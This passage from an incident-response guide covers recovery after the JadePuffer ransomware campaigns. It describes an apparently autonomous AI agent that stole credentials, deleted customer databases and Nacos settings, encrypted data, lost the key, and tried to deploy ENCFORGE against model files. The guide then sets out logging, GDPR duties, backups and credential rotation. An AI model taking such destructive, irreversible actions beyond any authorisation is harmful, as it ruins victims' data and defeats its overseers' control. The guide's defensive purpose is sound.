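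Owners can use the same comparison to test an attacker's claim to have stolen data. LevelBlue gives the example of an extortionist who says they took 250 GB from AWS storage. If the billing data shows an unexplained transfer of about that size, the claim is probably true. AWS's cost tool keeps 12 months of data by default but can lag by up to 24 hours, so it may not help on the day the ransom note arrives.

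### When the logs are missing

Cado Security's *Case Study Continued* describes an investigation from October 2022 in which a single storage access log explained a break-in. The attacker had logged in to an AWS account with a valid password, and the log showed that somebody had downloaded a file of credentials from a public bucket one minute earlier.

The same investigators could not tell what happened to a staff list that the attacker had copied from a database. The company had turned on logging for its existing buckets, but the attacker created a new bucket and put the list there. Billing data showed that about 200 MB had left AWS storage that day, but the list was only 802 bytes, too small for that total to show whether it had been taken. Cado Security concluded that the company had to assume the list had been stolen.

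Assuming theft is the right default. A company that says it found no evidence of theft should also say which logs it checked, because the statement means almost nothing if no log would have recorded the theft. The assumption should cover everything the attacker could read, but no more. In the example above, a company with good flow records and no audit log would have to assume it lost the table of names, but not the whole database.

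Owners can avoid Cado Security's problem by turning on storage logging for all buckets, including future ones, and sending the logs to a separate account that an intruder can't reach. If logging every bucket costs too much, Cado Security recommends logging at least the ones with sensitive data.

### Telling regulators and customers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may have to report an attack even if no data was stolen. A personal data breach includes unlawful destruction and loss as well as unauthorised access and disclosure. The databases that JadePuffer's agent deleted apparently held customer records. If the victim is subject to the GDPR, deleting them was a breach whether or not anyone had a copy.

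Article 33 of the GDPR requires the company responsible for the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay when the risk to them is likely to be high. Both duties depend on the risk, so they can apply without proof that somebody copied the data. A company has a good argument that the risk from disclosure is low if its logs show that nobody read the customer table, but without logs it can hardly make that argument and should normally notify.

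Encryption can remove the duty to tell customers if it makes the data unreadable to the attacker. Disk encryption would not have made the data unreadable here, because a database decrypts its data for anyone who logs in with sufficient rights.

A company often can't finish its investigation within 72 hours, but the GDPR lets it send the details in stages. In the first notice, the company can state what it knows and what it doesn't, for example that from 3 to 9 June an attacker could read names and email addresses, but that it has no logs showing whether the attacker copied them.

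These rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) ("Brussels wants to simplify the GDPR") reports that the position would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches companies must report, but that no obligation had changed as of 3 November. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

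## Restoring systems when paying cannot help

A ransomware victim can normally recover its data by restoring a backup or by paying for the decryption key. After the first JadePuffer campaign, paying would almost certainly not have recovered the data, so the victim needed a backup.

### The lost key

The agent never saved the key to the encrypted Nacos settings, and it deleted the originals. In *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), Morin says the model lost the key incidentally and no human planned it. But according to the article's summary, the agent decided to make the data unrecoverable. The security firm CybelAngel writes that JadePuffer demanded a ransom "knowing payment was impossible". Nothing in the published code shows such an intention.

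Even with the key, the victim could not have recovered the deleted customer databases, because the agent had not encrypted them first. The ransom might not have reached the operator either, since the Bitcoin address in the note may belong to a stranger. Any victim considering paying should first ask the extortionist to decrypt a sample.

Guessing the key is not feasible. The ransom note claims 256-bit encryption. Clark points out that MySQL uses 128 bits by default, but even a 128-bit key would take far too long to find by trying every possibility.

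### Where a copy of the key might survive

The published code sends the key to the victim's own database server, inside the command that encrypts the settings, although Clark writes that the code never transmitted it. According to Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5*, such keys are sent as readable text unless the connection is encrypted, and they appear in any log that records the command. Van Eeden (2014) complained in *Bug #72158 Prevent logging of encryption functions* that MySQL keeps passwords out of its logs but not these keys.

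An investigator should therefore look for the key in:

- MySQL's query or audit log, if the owner had turned one on
- the sample statements that recent MySQL versions keep in memory and lose at a restart
- any recording of network traffic between the two servers, since the published code does not ask for an encrypted connection
- the output log of the Langflow server, where the code ran
- the agent's own session record, which only the operator or the AI provider could supply.

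The key would be useful only if the encrypted table still existed. The agent later listed a database called "nacos-2.3.2" for deletion, but the encryption code had connected to one called "nacos". These may have been different databases, but Clark does not say. If the table survived, it would show the owner which 1,342 settings to rebuild even without the key, because the agent left their names readable.

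Other ransomware has also made recovery impossible through bad programming. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) describes a program that encrypts four pieces of each large file. Decrypting each piece requires the key and that piece's own random number, but VECT saves only the last of the four numbers. Computer Weekly reports that ransomware called Sicarii creates a new pair of keys each time it runs and discards the one needed for decryption. Researchers at the security company Halcyon suspect, with moderate confidence, that AI coding tools contributed to that mistake.

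Victims should still keep the encrypted files. VECT encrypts at most 128 KB of a large file, so nearly all of a 10 GB file remains readable. ENCFORGE also encrypts only parts of files, but Clark does not say how large those parts are.

### ENCFORGE and whether it ran

ENCFORGE encrypts file contents with a random key, then locks that key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can unlock it. A victim who paid could recover the files if the operator had kept the private key and was willing to use it. In the ransom note, the operator threatens to delete the key after seven days.

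The program looks for about 180 file types, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), checkpoints saved during training, datasets, and the vector indexes that AI applications use to find text with similar meaning. The operator can add more. The built-in help gives the example of LoRA adapters, small files that hold the changes made when a company fine-tunes an existing model on its own data.

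ENCFORGE also closes programs that are using the files it targets for encryption. Clark found Windows commands in it that delete the system's built-in snapshots, so a snapshot on the same machine is not a sufficient backup.

It is unclear whether ENCFORGE ever ran on the target. The download into the Langflow container had failed, yet the later scripts tried to copy the program from there to the host. The final script would have tried to launch ENCFORGE even if the copying had failed. The script then counted the files ending in `.locked`, but Clark does not publish the count.

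The agent may have obtained the file in a way that Clark's report doesn't describe. The Hacker News reasonably concludes that the evidence shows an attempt to encrypt files but not how many were encrypted.

Three other accounts describe greater damage, but none offers evidence beyond Sysdig's. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the attack encrypted model files and caused significant financial harm. Deshpande writes in *AI as the Weapon* that it encrypted many critical items. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes it sweeping every model on shared storage.

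### What to back up

| Asset | What to copy | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nacos settings | Exported files and a backup of the Nacos database | Relying on Nacos's own history |
| Databases | Full backups and the log of later changes | Leaving the log on the database server |
| Model weights | Every version in use, with its file hash and the software needed to run it | Saving an adapter but not the exact model it modifies |
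| Training data | Raw and cleaned data, labels, training code and settings | Keeping the only copy beside the model |
| Search indexes | The source documents, the model that indexed them and, if rebuilding is slow, the index | Saving the index but not the documents |

Nacos' *Operations And Troubleshooting* describes a history that lets administrators undo changes to settings, but the agent deleted that history along with the settings. Huawei Cloud's *Managing Nacos Engine Configurations* recommends exporting the settings to files as an offline backup.

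To restore a MySQL database, the owner needs a full backup and the binary log, which records every later change. MySQL turns this log on by default but stores it in the server's data folder, where an attacker who controls the server can delete it. The owner should copy the log off the server every few minutes.

MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions* explains how to undo a table deletion. The owner restores the last full backup, finds the deletion in the binary log and replays the log up to the entry just before it.

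In the first campaign, this method would also have restored the attacker's Nacos administrator account, because the agent added it several minutes before deleting the settings. The owner would have had to stop the replay before 19:34:24, when the account first appeared, or delete the account before starting Nacos.

### Copies the attacker cannot change

Clark recommends offline or immutable snapshots of models. Nobody can change or delete an immutable snapshot before a set date. Many cloud storage services offer locks that prevent even the account's administrator from doing so.

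The backup copies also need a separate account whose credentials are not stored on any production server. CybelAngel likewise advises keeping backups out of reach of credentials an attacker already holds. The MinIO store in the first campaign held a bucket of backups, and the default login the agent used to open the store would normally have let it delete them.

The owner should keep some copies for months, because an intruder may have altered files weeks before anybody notices. The last clean copy of a model can be hard to find, because some backup software detects encryption by checking whether a file's contents have become random, and model weights already look almost random. Deshpande, who works for the backup company Druva, recommends checking instead whether the file still has the structure its format requires.

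A restore test shows whether the copies work. The owner should restore Nacos and its database on an isolated machine, count the settings and start a program that depends on them. To test a model, the owner should load it, ask it a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with saved ones. By timing the whole exercise, the company can learn how long a real outage would last.

### What it costs to rebuild a model

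Clark's estimate of $75,000 to $500,000 for rebuilding a fine-tuned model covers several training runs and the engineers' time. Outsiders can't check it because the report doesn't give the model's size, the number of runs or the hourly rates. The report's introduction says that training one model can cost "upwards of $500,000", but the detailed estimate has $500,000 as the maximum.

A rebuild could cost less than the original work. Clark attributes much of that original cost to experiments, and a team that still has its data, code and notes doesn't have to repeat the failed ones. If the attacker also destroyed the training data, the team has to reconstruct it first, which could cost far more than the training.

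A production model is a set of files, so a company can restore an encrypted one from an intact copy, which works as well as the original. Clark's claim that such models often cannot be restored from backups is true only if the company has no usable backup. Clark's own report recommends keeping intact copies.

The report's better argument is that old backups lack any training done since they were made. This matters for a model still in training, but a finished model doesn't change, so a six-month-old copy is as good as one from yesterday.

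### How often to copy a model in training

Suppose a company spends the same amount each day for 100 days to train a model. On Clark's figures, a day's work costs between $750 and $5,000. An attack at a random time destroys half a backup interval's work on average and a whole interval's work at worst.

| Time between copies | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $11,250 to $75,000 | $22,500 to $150,000 |
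| 7 days | $2,625 to $17,500 | $5,250 to $35,000 |
| 1 day | $375 to $2,500 | $750 to $5,000 |

More frequent copies cost more to store and check. If each copy costs *c*, a day's work is worth *r*, the chance of a destructive attack on any day is *q*, and the company makes a copy every *T* days, the average cost per day is

*c* / *T* + *q* × *r* × *T* / 2

The cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*c* / (*q* × *r*)). If each copy costs $5 and the chance of an attack is 5% a year, the best interval is about ten days for the cheaper model and four days for the expensive one.

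The 5% is a guess. A company four times as likely to suffer an attack should make copies twice as often. Daily copies would cost only $500 over the whole project, so it would be sensible for most companies to choose them anyway to avoid a rare but large loss.

### The order of recovery

Recovery can begin once defenders have contained the intruder. The replacement server should stay off the network until the last step, because an attacker could otherwise use the old flaw to steal its new credentials.

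1. Preserve the evidence. The owner copies disks, memory and logs, and keeps the encrypted files and ransom note. MySQL should keep running, cut off from the network, until somebody has copied the statements it holds in memory.
2. Rebuild from clean images. They should come from a trusted source and not from the old host, where an intruder with Docker access could have altered them. Some model formats can run code when a program loads them, so the owner should check restored models against their recorded hashes first.
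3. Replace every credential the server could read.
4. Close the entry point.
5. Reconnect one system at a time, starting with databases, then Nacos, then the programs that get their settings from it. Alerts on the cancelled credentials will show if the attacker tries them again.

The third step usually takes the most work. In the JadePuffer campaigns, the list would have been long.

| Credentials to replace | Why the attacker may have them |
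|---|---|
| AI provider and cloud keys | The agent searched Langflow's environment |
| Keys that users saved in Langflow | The agent copied Langflow's database |
| MinIO's login and the key pair stored there | The agent used the login and read the key pair |
| All MySQL passwords | The agent had root access |
| Nacos passwords and signing key | The agent controlled the database of accounts, and may have read the key elsewhere |
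| Passwords inside the Nacos settings | The agent could read all the settings before encrypting them |
| Credentials of every program on the Langflow host | The agent had access to the Docker socket in the second campaign |

Restoring a backup of Nacos also restores the old passwords in its settings, which is easy to overlook. The owner has to change those passwords before any program uses the restored settings.

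Changing the MySQL root password may not be enough either, because the new one could leak the same way until the owner finds out where the old one leaked. This is another reason to block root logins from other machines.

The operator's return to the same Langflow server shows why the fourth step is necessary. Researchers may have left that server open on purpose, but a company that restored its data without fixing the flaw would have been exposed to the same attack. A rebuilt Langflow server needs at least version 1.13.0, because the 1.3.0 that Clark recommends is not enough.
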